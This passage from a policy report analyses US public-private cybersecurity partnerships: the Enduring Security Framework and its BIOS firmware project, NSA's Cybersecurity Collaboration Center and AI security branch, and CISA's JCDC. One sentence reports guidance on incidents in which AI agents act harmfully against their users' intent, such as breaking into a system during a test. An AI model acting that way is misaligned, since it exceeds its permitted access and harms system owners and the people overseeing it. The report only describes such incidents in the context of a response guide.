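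Some large companies also bear more of the harm themselves. A utility that serves a whole region loses sales throughout it when its grid fails. If it bore 80 of the 100 units, the only worthwhile measures it would refuse would be those that cost more than 80 percent of the loss they prevented, so the underfunding would be slight. An academic survey cited by the Congressional Research Service found that collaboration suits risks like these, whose harm is easier to divide and contain.

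Size does not solve the problem in the worst cases, though. Even a large utility does not pay for everything its customers lose in a blackout. Bankruptcy limits what any company can lose, so the company bears a smaller share of the damage as the disaster grows. A very large company also has more reason than a small one to expect a rescue.

The reply most favorable to partnerships is that companies often misjudge the risk, so good information can change what they spend. Hayes and Ebinger's interviewees said that the risk of a catastrophic attack was hard to estimate. *Public-Private Partnerships for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that a partnership's success ultimately depends on how participants perceive its costs and benefits. Officials with access to intelligence may be able to change those perceptions. In the worked example, the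 company bought the separate network after learning that an attack was twice as likely.

It is unclear how often this happens. In a 2013 GAO report that Carr cites, companies said they had limited their involvement because the government had not made a convincing business case for substantial new spending. A better briefing might have persuaded them to spend more, or the government may have had no convincing case to make because most of the benefits would have gone to other people.

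Comparing companies' spending before and after briefings would help separate these explanations. DHS said in 2018 that it would survey the electricity industry on whether the information it gave companies was linked to their investment in protection against electromagnetic hazards, such as solar storms. Even a clear link would leave some doubt about whether the information caused the investment, because companies that already worry about a hazard are more likely both to seek briefings and to spend on protection.

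### Changing what the company pays

Governments can also change the company's share of the loss. Finland's 2013 Energy Market Act uses price incentives to reward electricity distributors for more resilient networks and imposes substantial fees on those that miss their targets. In the worked example, a law that made the gas company compensate customers for another 20 units of expected loss would raise its share to 40 percent. The company would then make the choice the public would want, buying the separate network but not the backup control room.

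Officials can also order a measure directly, as the Transportation Security Administration did for pipelines after the Colonial attack. The OECD cautions that regulation can be costly and lag behind technology, and that customers may end up paying for excessive requirements. An official who ordered the backup control room at the original level of risk would make the company spend 15 units to prevent 10. To avoid such mistakes, regulators need to know how a failure in one place spreads, but only 36 percent of the countries in the OECD survey had mapped how their sectors depend on one another.

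Voluntary bodies can supply some of that knowledge. When CISA drafted its mandatory incident reporting rule, it used plans that the sectors had written under the voluntary system to help decide which companies to cover. The underfunding argument therefore weakens the case for partnership as a substitute for regulation more than the case for partnership as a source of information for regulators. But companies may disclose less if they expect regulators to use their disclosures to write rules, because they fear having to pay for the repairs, the same reason that the OECD gave.

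## The case for classified executive forums and the Enduring Security Framework

The underfunding argument is about what each infrastructure owner chooses to spend on protection, but owners can't fix some weaknesses themselves. A flaw in the code that starts a computer endangers every hospital, bank and utility that owns the machine. Only the few companies that make computers and chips can remove it, and their fix reaches every buyer. Advocates of small classified forums therefore think officials should concentrate on those companies' executives.

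Intelligence agencies can warn these executives about foreign operations that leave no trace a victim could find. Landau (2014), in *Under the Radar*, a history of NSA's work to protect private communications, describes how the agency told IBM in the 1970s that Soviet agents were listening to its executives' conversations. IBM carried these conversations over its own microwave radio network, so anyone with a receiver close enough could pick up the signal, and the company had little chance of noticing. But companies sometimes see an attack first. Google asked NSA for help only after it discovered that intruders were stealing its intellectual property. Landau thinks Google was right to ask, because no other agency had the necessary expertise.

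Manufacturers matter because they can spread the cost of a fix across many customers. If a computer maker spends $5 million redesigning its startup code and then sells 25 million machines, the fix costs 20 cents a machine, and no customer has to approve it or even know about it. If every hospital had to buy its own protection, many would refuse, as the gas company did with the separate control network. But the maker bears only part of the loss when its computers fail, so it may hesitate to pay for a fix unless its rivals do too. A meeting of all the main makers helps them act together.

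Advocates want chief executives to attend classified briefings because they can order their companies to fix security weaknesses. According to GBH's radio report *Cyber Briefings Scare the Bejeezus Out of CEOs* (2012), executives received a one-day top-secret clearance, and officials hoped they would then deal with the weaknesses they had heard about. Richard Bejtlich of the security firm Mandiant said that for one chief executive he knew, hearing about the threat from NSA's director had been "a life-changing experience". His account is secondhand, and he did not say what the company did afterward.

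### How the ESF began

The main American forum of this kind is the ESF. Officials say it began in 2009, and the record supports them. An undated official booklet, *Enduring Security Framework*, traces the forum to growing concern about foreign purchases of American companies and to informal talks that Gordon England, the deputy secretary of defense, had held with industry. In October 2008 NSA received the job of setting up the forum with DHS. The deputy secretary of defense hosted the first meeting of its executive group in January 2009.

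GBH put the launch at the end of 2008, which fits the preparations. Keith Alexander, then NSA's director, wrote in a June 2012 email that two deputy secretaries and 18 chief executives had launched the ESF "about three years ago" (Schmidt and Alexander, 2012, NSA's release of his correspondence with Google's leaders). That would mean mid-2009, though he was probably rounding. January 2009 is the best founding date because the executives' first recorded meeting took place then. Some technical work may have started earlier, since the ESF booklet lists a high-performance computing project that began in October 2008.

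The forum stayed small. The booklet appears to show 13 industry members in 2010 and 34 in 2023, with most of the growth after 2018. The early members came from information technology and the defense industry, and the communications sector joined in 2021. The reason the 2010 count is lower than Alexander's 18 chief executives is unclear, but some of those who helped launch the forum may not have become regular members.

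### Who took part, and at what level

The ESF worked at three levels. The top one, the Executive Steering Group, brought chief executives together with the deputy secretaries of defense and homeland security and the Director of National Intelligence to set strategy. An Operations Group of chief technology officers and senior officials, including the heads of NSA and CISA, turned the strategy into projects. Working panels of specialists studied particular threats and recommended fixes. NSA provided the secretariat and held the meetings under CIPAC's legal authority.

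Alexander's emails show how the levels worked together. In early 2012 the ESF began working on mobile device security, and a group drawn mainly from Google, Apple and Microsoft agreed on core principles. Alexander then invited Eric Schmidt, Google's chairman, to a classified briefing near San Jose airport on August 8. He explained that when a project reached this point, NSA briefed the chief executives of key companies on the threat and asked them to commit to going ahead. Schmidt replied that he could not attend because he would be on the East Coast.

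So the executives were there mostly to approve and fund a plan that their engineers had already worked out. This supports the idea that senior people are useful, but as the last step in a technical collaboration that had to succeed first. The exchange also shows that executives can be hard to assemble. Alexander told Schmidt that Google's participation would be essential but still couldn't get him to attend. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, had attended earlier sessions but couldn't make this one either.

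Public records of the executive meetings are thin. CIPAC's *Cross-Sector Enduring Security Framework Working Group Executive Steering Group Meeting Agenda* (2016) covers a meeting of just over three hours, with a classified threat briefing, an "agenda for strategic action" and a classified discussion of national security. The CIPAC agenda for September 2017 includes a discussion of the ESF's own structure. The latest public agenda for the group appears to be CIPAC's *Cross-Sector Enduring Security Framework Working Group Executive Steering Group Agenda* (2019), whose headings, such as "Defining the Problem", don't identify the subject. None of these agendas lists the attendees or records any decisions.

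### The threat to computer firmware

Defenders of the ESF most often cite its work on the BIOS (basic input/output system), which is firmware, or low-level software stored on a chip inside the computer. It is the first software to run when the computer starts, and it checks the hardware and loads the operating system. An attacker who corrupts it can leave the computer unable to start.

In spring 2010, officials told a classified meeting of chief executives, "We can turn your computer into a brick", according to a participant cited by GBH. Several of GBH's sources said the warning came from research into a design flaw in American computers, which an adversary could conceivably use to install firmware that made a machine useless. The manufacturers already knew about the flaw but had not realized it could be used to destroy a computer. They later ordered changes to fix it. The project ran from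 September 2010 to June 2011, according to the ESF booklet, and Alexander's email lists the main companies involved as Intel, AMD, HP, Dell and Microsoft.

In the same months, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, published a description of the kind of fix the makers would have needed. *BIOS Protection Guidelines* (Cooper, Polk and colleagues, 2011) recommends that manufacturers design computers to accept a BIOS update only if a valid digital signature shows that it is authentic, and to block every other way of changing the BIOS except an optional method that requires someone to be physically at the machine. The timing fits the ESF project, but the acknowledgments credit neither the ESF nor NSA, so the connection is an inference.

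A more dramatic version of the story appeared in December 2013, when NSA was under pressure over the surveillance programs Edward Snowden had exposed. In CBS News' *NSA speaks out on Snowden, spying* (2013), the agency's head of cyber defense, Debora Plunkett, said an analyst had seen that a foreign state intended to develop and use a weapon to destroy computers. The attackers would have disguised it as a software update. She said it would have worked and could have taken down the US economy. Unnamed experts told CBS that the state was China. Plunkett credited NSA and the computer makers. The link to the ESF comes from CIO's reporting on Alexander's emails.

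In the 2012 account, American researchers had found out how to exploit a flaw, and an adversary could conceivably do the same. By 2013, the accounts described a foreign plot. In the booklet, the ESF's first chief, Anne Neuberger, says the work protected millions of computers against "an imminent threat". Both versions may be true, because officials may have learned of the plot from intelligence they could not discuss in 2012. But the version that makes the ESF look most valuable relies entirely on the word of officials who had a reason to defend NSA or the forum.

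Security researchers doubted the broadcast at the time. Robert Graham of Errata Security (2013) objected that it contained no technical details and that any malicious software can destroy BIOS. Dan Kaminsky said in InformationWeek's *NSA's Malware Heroics Questioned By Security Experts* that such an attack was certainly possible but nobody knew whether it had happened in this case. Graham Cluley asked in *NSA claims it thwarted BIOS malware plot* how the makers had closed the flaw when nobody had noticed a mass firmware update. The makers may have fixed new models and left older machines exposed until their owners replaced them.

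A weaker doubt comes from emptywheel's *Did NSA Just Reveal Its China BIOS Story Was Made Up?* (2017), which examined NSA's notice to Congress about the classified information it had given the program. The readable parts do not mention the plot, but NSA blacked out some of the notice, and one item refers vaguely to government efforts against cyber threats, which could cover it.

| Claim | Who supports it | What outsiders can check |
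|---|---|---|
| Officials warned executives in spring 2010 | Unnamed participants, in GBH's report | Alexander's emails confirm that such briefings took place |
| Five vendors worked with NSA on the BIOS | Alexander, in a private email | The email itself, which he did not write for publication |
| Makers changed their computers | Unnamed sources, in GBH's report | NIST's guidelines are public, but no count of changed machines is |
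| A foreign state planned to destroy computers | Plunkett, on television | Nothing |
| The work protected millions of computers from an imminent threat | Neuberger, in the official booklet | Nothing |

A handful of competitors very likely worked together on a weakness that none of them had taken seriously enough alone, which supports the executive model. It is unknown whether their work prevented an attack, and it did not make computers hard to destroy in general. In a March message to a mailing list for firmware developers, *NIST 800-147 BIOS Protection Guidelines*, Minnich (2013) pointed to the "trivial ease" with which people had bricked some Samsung laptops. He presumed that the laptops met the NIST standard but had not checked.

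### Objections to a small classified room

Five companies could do most of the BIOS work, but few industries have so few suppliers. Thousands of water utilities, for example, each run their own equipment. A forum for selected executives does little for companies outside it, and its members may not be free to pass on what they learn. Mike McConnell, a former Director of National Intelligence, called this "the policy dilemma" in 2012 and wanted a way to give companies threat information at an unclassified level and in real time.

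NSA is also an awkward partner because it both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones. Some of the weapons that officials described to the chief executives belonged to NSA and US Cyber Command. Officials justified describing them by saying that other countries could steal them or build similar tools. An agency that uses security flaws in its own operations has a reason to keep some of them secret, so executives could not know which ones the briefings left out.

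Landau gives two examples of this conflict. In the 2000s, NSA promoted an encryption algorithm that was insecure, at least against NSA itself. News reports in October 2013 revealed that the agency had been intercepting traffic between the data centers of large internet companies, apparently including Google's. Google staff had worked on ESF projects a year or two earlier. Landau nevertheless concludes that NSA's defensive work for private companies was real and appropriate, and that the public had largely overlooked it.

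Civil liberties groups objected to the secrecy. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had sued NSA for records of the agency's cooperation with Google, as EPIC's *New Documents Reveal Close Ties Between NSA and Tech Companies* (2014) recounts. Jennifer Granick, a lawyer quoted in La Quadrature du Net's *emails reveal close Google relationship with NSA*, said the emails showed informal sharing without a "known, transparent, concrete, established methodology". CIPAC's charter addressed part of this complaint by giving the ESF a legal framework, but the meetings stayed closed.

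### From private fixes to published guidance

For its first decade, the ESF worked mostly out of public view. After the BIOS project, its panels dealt with mobile devices, attacks that flood networks with traffic, destructive malware and the risks of outsourcing network services. The ESF first put its name on a public product in May 2021, with a paper on threats to 5G mobile networks. The White House had issued a national strategy on 5G security, and the ESF was assigned to identify the threats and ways to reduce them.

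NSA's *Press Releases & Statements* lists ten announcements of ESF guidance between September 2022 and July 30, 2024. Four concern the software supply chain, including how to use a software bill of materials (a list of the components in a program). Three deal with mobile networks, and two with identity management, or how an organization controls who can log in to its systems. The remaining one recommends ways for government, industry and academia to take part in the organizations that write technical standards.

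These papers do a different job from the BIOS project. NSA's *Collaborative Partnerships* says the forum "produces cybersecurity guidance on chronic challenges", while the original case for the forum rested on an urgent threat that a few vendors could remove. Any company can read the guidance, including small ones that would never be invited to a classified briefing. But each company has to decide whether to pay to follow it, so the underfunding problem returns. Writing a paper on log-in practices also doesn't obviously require chief executives with top-secret clearances.

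The change may also be smaller than it looks. Calling the 5G paper the first "publicly attributed" product implies that earlier work reached the public under other names, as the NIST guidelines may have. Panels may still have arranged private fixes that officials could not announce. Some of the newer subjects suit guidance better, because thousands of organizations write software and no small group can secure it for everyone. Still, the published work resembles what NIST and CISA already produce, and it is weaker evidence for the executive model than the BIOS project.

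### No public audit and no outcome measure

No public audit of the ESF by GAO or an inspector general appears to exist, and nobody has published an outcome measure for it. The official booklet reports the number of members, project dates and praise from participants, which are activity measures or testimony. In one endorsement, Mike Gordon, who chaired the defense industry's SCC, praised the technical insights and the chance to help shape solutions but gave no figures.

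Officials may have evaluated the forum in secret. NSA's inspector general has published unclassified summaries of its work since 2018, but MeriTalk reported at the time that the individual audits remained on a classified site. In 2010, GAO reviewed the Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative, a largely classified federal program of the same period, and found that it had no measures of its effectiveness. GAO also found that officials had not clearly justified classifying so much of the program and that this secrecy hindered coordination with companies. These findings concern the wider initiative and are not an audit of the ESF.

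Alexander told Brin in December 2011 that he wanted the ESF's efforts to have "a measurable impact". The BIOS project's impact, at least, would have been fairly easy to measure. Researchers could have bought business computers made before and after 2011 and tested how many rejected an unsigned BIOS update. This would have shown whether the fix reached customers, though even a large improvement would not prove that the ESF caused it, since the makers also had NIST's guidelines.

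### What has happened since 2025

The ESF was still planning new work at the end of 2024. CIPAC's *Cross-Sector Enduring Security Framework Working Group Agenda* (2024) shows that members met on December 5 to discuss the move to encryption that quantum computers cannot break and to consider new topics. An earlier CIPAC agenda shows that the group heard threat briefings and held a panel discussion on AI in February.

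DHS ended CIPAC three months after the December meeting, which removed the authority the ESF had used to meet. CISA has since archived its *Cross Sector* page of ESF agendas, citing the termination. In November 2025, NSA still said on its website that the ESF operated under CIPAC. The site's menu listed the ESF in April 2025 but no longer did by August 2026.

Officials do not appear to have announced that the ESF has closed or moved to ANCHOR-CI. A cross-sector council under the new framework could give it a legal basis, and its members may have kept meeting in some other form. The telecommunications industry's decision to freeze its work with NSA in 2025 suggests that at least one of the three participating sectors pulled back. The ESF does not seem to have published anything since its July 2024 paper on standards.

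## The case for daily working-level collaboration at NSA and CISA

The BIOS project needed chief executives to approve a change to a product, but most intrusions call for a smaller, faster response. Attackers rent servers and register domain names, then drop them once defenders notice, so a warning that waits for the next executive meeting may be out of date. Advocates of working-level collaboration want government analysts and company engineers to trade technical details constantly, mostly without involving their bosses. Morgan Adamski, then chief of the CCC, argued that the only way to deal with the threat was to "communicate and collaborate in real-time", according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Celebrates First Anniversary of Cyber Collaboration Center*.

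The argument also rests on what each side can see. NSA follows foreign hackers abroad but has little view of American companies' networks. Bailey Bickley, who leads the CCC's work on protecting defense contractors, told ClearanceJobs that the agency "rightly" lacks that view. A contractor's engineers can see an odd login on their own network but may not know whether it came from a careless employee or a foreign intelligence service. If they send the details to an analyst who has been following that service, both sides can learn something the same day. A council that meets every few months cannot exchange information that quickly, and a chief executive would have little to add to the technical discussion.

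According to Defense Daily's *NSA Collaboration With DIB Paying Dividends For Cybersecurity In Other Sectors*, Rob Joyce, who then ran NSA's cybersecurity work, said that combining information from defense companies with signals intelligence (intercepted foreign communications) had led to some large operations to disrupt attackers. Joyce was describing his own program, however.

Working-level staff also have less authority than executives. An analyst can persuade an engineer to block a server, but neither can approve a $5 million redesign.

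### How NSA's center works

NSA set up the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center (CCC) in December 2020 to help protect the defense industrial base, the companies that design and build equipment for the military. The center grew out of earlier experiments, including a 2011 pilot that used government threat data to protect defense contractors. It works with large companies and their service providers mainly by exchanging analysis, and with small contractors mainly by giving them free security services.

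The center's working space is unclassified, so an engineer without a clearance can meet with an NSA analyst there. Between visits, they write to each other through standing online channels. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NSA, Navy See Collaboration, Training as Key to Improving Cybersecurity Posture*, NSA specialist Josiah Dykstra described the exchange as two-way and said partners talk "physically and virtually" about what they are seeing.

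NSA (2024), the agency's annual cybersecurity review, describes a case from fiscal 2024 in which an initial exchange with companies led to further findings. Several companies sent NSA tips about suspicious activity, which its analysts used to discover hackers scanning defense contractors' systems for a known flaw. The CCC warned the contractors before anyone could detect a break-in. Further work with the companies exposed more of the hackers' servers and methods, which NSA linked to China. The review does not name the companies or the flaw.

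The center can also do some of what the ESF did for computer makers. Jami Wise, deputy chief of NSA's China Strategy Center, told a conference that the agency had learned that attackers were targeting a capability offered by one of the CCC's partners. The Washington Times (2024) reported that NSA bought one of the devices for its experts to examine while it worked with four companies to reduce the danger. In the center's first year, NSA also told Microsoft about five critical flaws in Exchange, its widely used email server, so that the company could fix them, according to AFCEA, a professional association for military communications. Neither case seems to have required a meeting of chief executives, perhaps because a software patch costs a vendor much less than redesigned hardware.

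### Taking the secrets out

An NSA analyst usually knows more than a company needs to know. Suppose the agency intercepts a message in which a foreign officer tells a colleague to attack American shipyards from a particular domain name. The message is secret because releasing it would show the officer that NSA can read his mail. The shipyards need only the domain name, some idea of when the attack might come, and advice on what to look for in their records. Intelligence agencies often write a second version of a report that omits the source and collection method, and they can release this version more widely.

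Sharing even a domain name can reveal how NSA learned of it. If every shipyard blocks a domain before the attackers have used it, the attackers may guess that someone is reading their messages. NSA could wait until a company finds the domain in its own records and then cite the company as the source, but the warning may then come too late to act on. NSA did not explain in its 2024 review how analysts make this choice or how often they hold a warning back, so outsiders can't judge how much useful information never reaches companies.

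One of the center's free services, protective DNS (domain name system), partly avoids the problem. When an employee clicks a link, the computer first looks up the domain name's numerical address. NSA's service checks each lookup against a list that includes the agency's threat data and blocks connections to malicious domains. The contractor is protected without having to read an intelligence report, and nobody has to explain why a domain is on the list.

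The center offered three services at first and added the penetration testing in fiscal 2024.

| Free service | What it does | What the company still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Protective DNS | Blocks connections to known malicious domains | Send its lookups through the service |
| Attack surface management | Finds weaknesses in systems that outsiders can reach over the internet | Fix them |
| Threat intelligence collaboration | Gives contractors non-public warnings and lets them question NSA analysts | Have someone who can act on the warnings |
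| Autonomous penetration testing | Uses AI to search a company's internal network for ways in, as an intruder would | Fix the holes and run the test again |

According to NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services* page, any company with a defense contract or subcontract, or with access to non-public Defense Department information, is eligible for the program. A company joins by confirming that it qualifies and signing an agreement. The enrollment steps in NSA's *DIB Services* (2024) do not include getting a security clearance. In a testimonial NSA chose for its own leaflet, one contractor said it had configured its firewall for the services within 15 minutes.

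NSA's services also change the underfunding argument because they work partly as a subsidy. The gas company in the worked example received a free briefing but still had to buy its own protection. A contractor that uses protective DNS pays little beyond staff time, and taxpayers cover the rest, including the share that protects the military and the public. But a free scan doesn't pay for repairs, and a small company may learn about a weakness and still leave it alone because it is expensive to fix.

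In a small trial of the penetration testing, companies found more than 25,000 weaknesses in their internal networks and quickly fixed thousands of the most serious, according to NSA. The fixes are better evidence than a count of alerts because they show that companies changed their defenses. NSA did not report how many serious weaknesses remained unfixed, or how many the companies would have found with a commercial test.

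### What the partner numbers count

NSA's figures for fiscal 2024, which ended that September, are large.

| Measure | NSA's figure for fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|
| Companies in the defense industrial base | More than 100,000 |
| Industry partners of the CCC | More than 1,300, up from one in four years |
| Companies enrolled in the free services | 1,000 |
| Collaboration channels | More than 800 |
| Analytical exchanges | About 35,000 |

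The last four are activity measures that NSA reported about itself. Even if all the partners were defense contractors, they would make up only about 1.3 percent of the defense industry, and the enrolled companies would make up at most 1 percent. NSA also appears to count partners loosely, since it lists the 1,300 as partners from the defense industry, while The Washington Times that September described more than 1,000 partners as cybersecurity companies.

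The 35,000 exchanges average about 44 for each of the 800 channels, or less than one a week. Some partners probably talk to NSA every day and others hardly at all, but the agency did not publish a breakdown by partner. It also did not define an exchange, so a long joint investigation may count the same as a single question.

A small share of companies can still matter a great deal if they are the right ones. NSA says its partners have helped it extend protection to "billions of endpoints", meaning computers, phones and other devices. Large software and internet companies can protect many devices with a single fix, as the computer makers could with the BIOS. But NSA's figure is a measure of how many devices the partners can reach, not how many attacks they have stopped.

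NSA reports that the program blocked over 3.4 million threats to more than 20 companies that supply US forces in Europe, and that its own threat data accounted for 3.2 million of these, or 94 percent. This suggests that NSA's data makes the filter more effective. But the count may include thousands of attempts by one infected computer to reach the same malicious domain, and a commercial filter might have blocked many of the same domains.

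The center's work with more than 50 shipping and air carriers used by the military is smaller but easier to interpret. NSA found that several had software with known flaws that hackers were trying to exploit. It alerted the carriers, which patched their systems within hours and confirmed that nobody had broken in. It is unknown whether the hackers would have succeeded without the warning.

### NSA's AI security center

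NSA has extended the same model to AI. According to SecurityWeek, it launched the Artificial Intelligence Security Center as a branch of the CCC in September 2023, after a study identified protecting AI models from theft and sabotage as a major concern. Paul Nakasone, then NSA's director, said the center would help industry understand threats to its intellectual property, Breaking Defense reported.

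The branch is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. In late September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most official documents. The order gave the new term the same legal definition for now, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains. Older NSA pages, including an April 2026 copy of the CCC's main page, use the previous name. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page still places the branch inside the CCC and lists its tasks as finding weaknesses in AI systems, working with industry and developing good security practice.

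Much of its visible output is guidance. In April 2024 it led a paper on running AI systems securely, and in 2025 it announced advice on protecting the data that companies use to train and operate AI (NSA, 2025). The newest paper, announced on October 20 (NSA, 2026), is closer to the concerns of frontier AI developers. In it, NSA, NIST's AI center, CISA and others set out ten practices for incidents in which AI agents do something harmful that their users did not intend, such as breaking into a system during a test. Like the ESF's later papers, this guidance is open to everyone and voluntary.

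Less is public about the direct work with developers. Kristina Walter, who took over the CCC in June 2024, told The Washington Times in September that her team was forming a few select partnerships with "big frontier companies." She would not name the companies. NSA would tell them what it knew about foreign states that were attacking or misusing AI systems, and they could then shut down the activity. Nakasone had joined OpenAI's board by then, but Walter said her team had not dealt with him in that role.

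Walter also said that the CCC's work with companies had no part in offensive operations, and that partners could do what they wanted with the information they received. That freedom would be an advantage over the ESF's classified briefings.

Since then, NSA has taken on other roles with the same developers. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, created a voluntary program in which developers can give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and NSA's director decides which models qualify. In August, NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to every model, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). NSA was already experimenting with versions of Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, to test American military networks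 and to judge how well the model could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. About six Anthropic engineers were working on site at NSA to help it use Mythos, according to anonymous sources in a Financial Times report summarized by Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026).

A developer may therefore deal with NSA as a source of warnings, a tester of its models and a customer that spies on foreign networks. This closer contact could help if engineers on both sides get to know each other, but it also makes Walter's assurance harder to rely on. She spoke for one center, and a developer that reports a weakness in its model to that center has to trust NSA to keep the report from staff who might want to exploit the weakness.

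### JCDC, the civilian counterpart

JCDC extends daily collaboration to infrastructure outside the defense industry. In the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2021, Congress told CISA to set up an office to plan cyber defense with companies, and CISA launched JCDC in August 2021. Its participants have included Microsoft, Amazon and Google, along with infrastructure operators, midsize security firms, nonprofits and foreign governments. They exchange signs of suspicious activity with officials and the people defending schools, hospitals, water systems and pipelines.

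JCDC also writes plans, including one published in 2023 for protecting remote monitoring software, which technology contractors use to manage their customers' computers. An intruder who takes over such a tool can reach all of a contractor's customers at once, so a plan agreed with the software's makers could protect many small organizations that would never join JCDC. Its other work has included risk assessments for particular sectors and exercises with newer industries.

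After two exercises with the AI industry in 2024, CISA published the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. In it, CISA asks AI developers, suppliers and users to report incidents and weaknesses voluntarily, lists the details that make a report useful, and explains how it will handle and share the information it receives. For a developer with no defense contract, this was a clearer way to reach the government than NSA's unnamed partnerships. Its value depends on CISA having staff to read the reports.

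By then, some of JCDC's members had misgivings. In POLITICO's *Washington recruited private hackers for help*, five outside security professionals who took part said that they and many colleagues were pulling back. The rest of the story's title blames pressure from the far right. Five people cannot speak for the whole membership, but their complaint shows a weakness of this model. The experts are volunteers, so they can leave quietly when the work becomes politically unpleasant, even if the information is good.

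The cuts at CISA did more obvious damage. JCDC has a small federal staff and relied on contractors from the firm ICF to write memos, arrange meetings and keep in touch with more than 100 other agencies. Its contract with ICF lapsed on July 25, 2025, because DHS did not renew it in time, and the number of ICF workers fell from over 100 to 10, three people familiar with the matter told Cybersecurity Dive. CISA kept the last 10 with emergency money that it had to renew every two weeks and could use only until the end of September. The agency said it was taking steps to avoid any effect on its mission but would not describe them.

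Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, had required that her office approve almost every contract, and one source said that more than a thousand similar requests were waiting. Nobody seems to have decided that JCDC was failing. Daily collaboration is more vulnerable to this kind of accidental delay than a council is, because a threat report loses value every day it goes unread, while a council can skip a meeting and resume later.

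JCDC survived, but its current staff size does not appear to be public. In June 2026, CISA as a whole was still rebuilding from its staff losses (Bhakta, 2026, *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*).

### How the two compare

| | CCC (NSA) | JCDC (CISA) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | NSA's duty to protect national security systems, plus an agreement with each company that uses the free services | The joint planning office that Congress ordered in the defense act for fiscal 2021 |
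| Staffing | NSA analysts, in numbers that its 2024 review does not give | A small federal team, with over 100 ICF contractors until July 2025 |
| What members receive | Threat data based on NSA's own intelligence, and free services for defense contractors | Warnings, joint plans and help coordinating the response to a major attack |
| What members give | Reports of what they see on their networks, and lookup traffic if they use protective DNS | Reports of what they see, and their experts' time |

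The CCC offers companies more because it has its own intelligence and a free product that works even when a company has no one to read warnings. JCDC depends more on what its members and other agencies choose to share, but it covers a broader range of organizations. A water utility or hospital without defense work cannot enroll in NSA's free services.

Neither body relied on CIPAC as heavily as the ESF did. An engineer who sends NSA a suspicious file is not giving the kind of group advice that the open-meeting rules cover. That may be one reason NSA was still offering its free services in April 2026, a year after DHS ended CIPAC. JCDC's joint plans are closer to group advice. The telecommunications industry's freeze shows that some companies hesitated to work with NSA too.

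NSA may soon change the CCC. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) reports that the agency planned to begin reorganizing around new mission centers, including one for AI, in October 2026 and to finish by January 2027. It is unclear where the CCC and its AI branch will fit.

For AI developers, the gap between the two agencies has widened. Under the June order, NSA's director is supposed to consult CISA about which models qualify for testing. But Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that in April, NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing institute had access to Mythos Preview and CISA did not. Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) reports that CISA was also missing from the White House's AI task force in October.

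## Who takes part and who stays out

All four views of partnership assume that the companies whose failure would do the most harm will take part. That was realistic for the BIOS project, which mainly needed five vendors. But representatives of the food and agriculture sector told GAO for a 2007 study that their sector had more than two million farms, a million restaurants and 150,000 meat processing plants.

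### What council representatives told GAO in 2007

In July 2007, GAO published a follow-up to its 2006 study of the sector councils. Its staff interviewed representatives of all 32 councils, 17 government and 15 private.

| What representatives reported | Number out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Existing relationships helped them set up or maintain the council | 9 |
| Continuing difficulty achieving and maintaining membership | 7 |
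| Continuing difficulty sharing information between government and companies | 11 |
| Concern about one of DHS's two main tools for sharing information | 6 |

Representatives gave different reasons for the membership problem. In health care, getting the sector's many members to participate was hard, and a government representative thought the first step was to make them more aware of the effort. Banking leaders said the work took too much time for smaller firms. If one person spends a day a week on council business, that takes 0.1 percent of a 200-person security team's time and 10 percent of a two-person team's.

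Government members were hard to recruit too. Information technology sector representatives said some officials had too many other duties to engage in joint meetings, which made it harder to persuade companies that the council was worth their time. Five sectors struggled to get state and local officials to take part, in some cases because there was no money for their travel.

The count of seven out of 32 may understate the problem, because GAO did not say that the other 25 councils were free of it. Many representatives offered no view on other questions in the same study. As in 2006, the interviews did not include companies that had stayed out.

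More representatives complained about sharing information than about membership, which suggests that companies join more readily than they share information. Three representatives said companies still feared that DHS might release what they submitted or use it against them in court or when writing regulations, even though the 2002 confidentiality law was supposed to prevent that.

### Joining, attending and contributing

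Companies can join a partnership without attending its meetings or sharing information. Suppose 60 of a sector's 200 companies belong to its council, 20 attend regularly, and six have described a weakness or an attack in the past year. An official could truthfully put participation at 30, 10 or 3 percent. If those six run most of the sector's equipment, they may be enough to write a good emergency plan, but the 140 companies outside the council may still miss its warnings.

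Trade associations make the first figure even less reliable. When an association with 500 member companies joins a council, the list grows by one name, whether the association forwards every warning to all 500 or mentions the council once a year in a newsletter. Its representative can describe the industry's general worries but can't commit members to fixing an unpatched controller, and usually doesn't know which members have one. A council of ten associations can therefore claim to speak for an entire industry even if none of that industry's engineers attend.

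There is no comprehensive data on participation in SCCs, so their reach is unknown, though the Congressional Research Service says that participation varies widely by sector. GAO told Congress in 2014 that DHS did not systematically record why companies accepted or declined its voluntary security surveys, or whether those that accepted then improved their security. Without a record of why companies declined, officials can't tell whether the reason was cost, legal risk or lack of interest, each of which would need a different response.

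A better measure would list the companies that matter most and record which of them join, attend and contribute. CISA's recent list of about 100 vital companies could be a starting point, although the agency drew it up to arrange talks.

### Two attempts at a food industry ISAC

The food industry formed one of the first ISACs in 2002, before DHS existed. The Food Marketing Institute, a trade association, hosted it and suspended it in 2008 for lack of activity, according to ASIS International's *Food Sector Abandons Its ISAC* (2008). "There's no information to be shared and analyzed; none going in," said Clay Detlefsen, a dairy trade association lawyer who spoke for the sector. The center had received no information about terrorist threats, apparently because nobody had detected any. Detlefsen also said that the industry's many trade groups existed mainly to share information with their members,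 so companies already had other sources.

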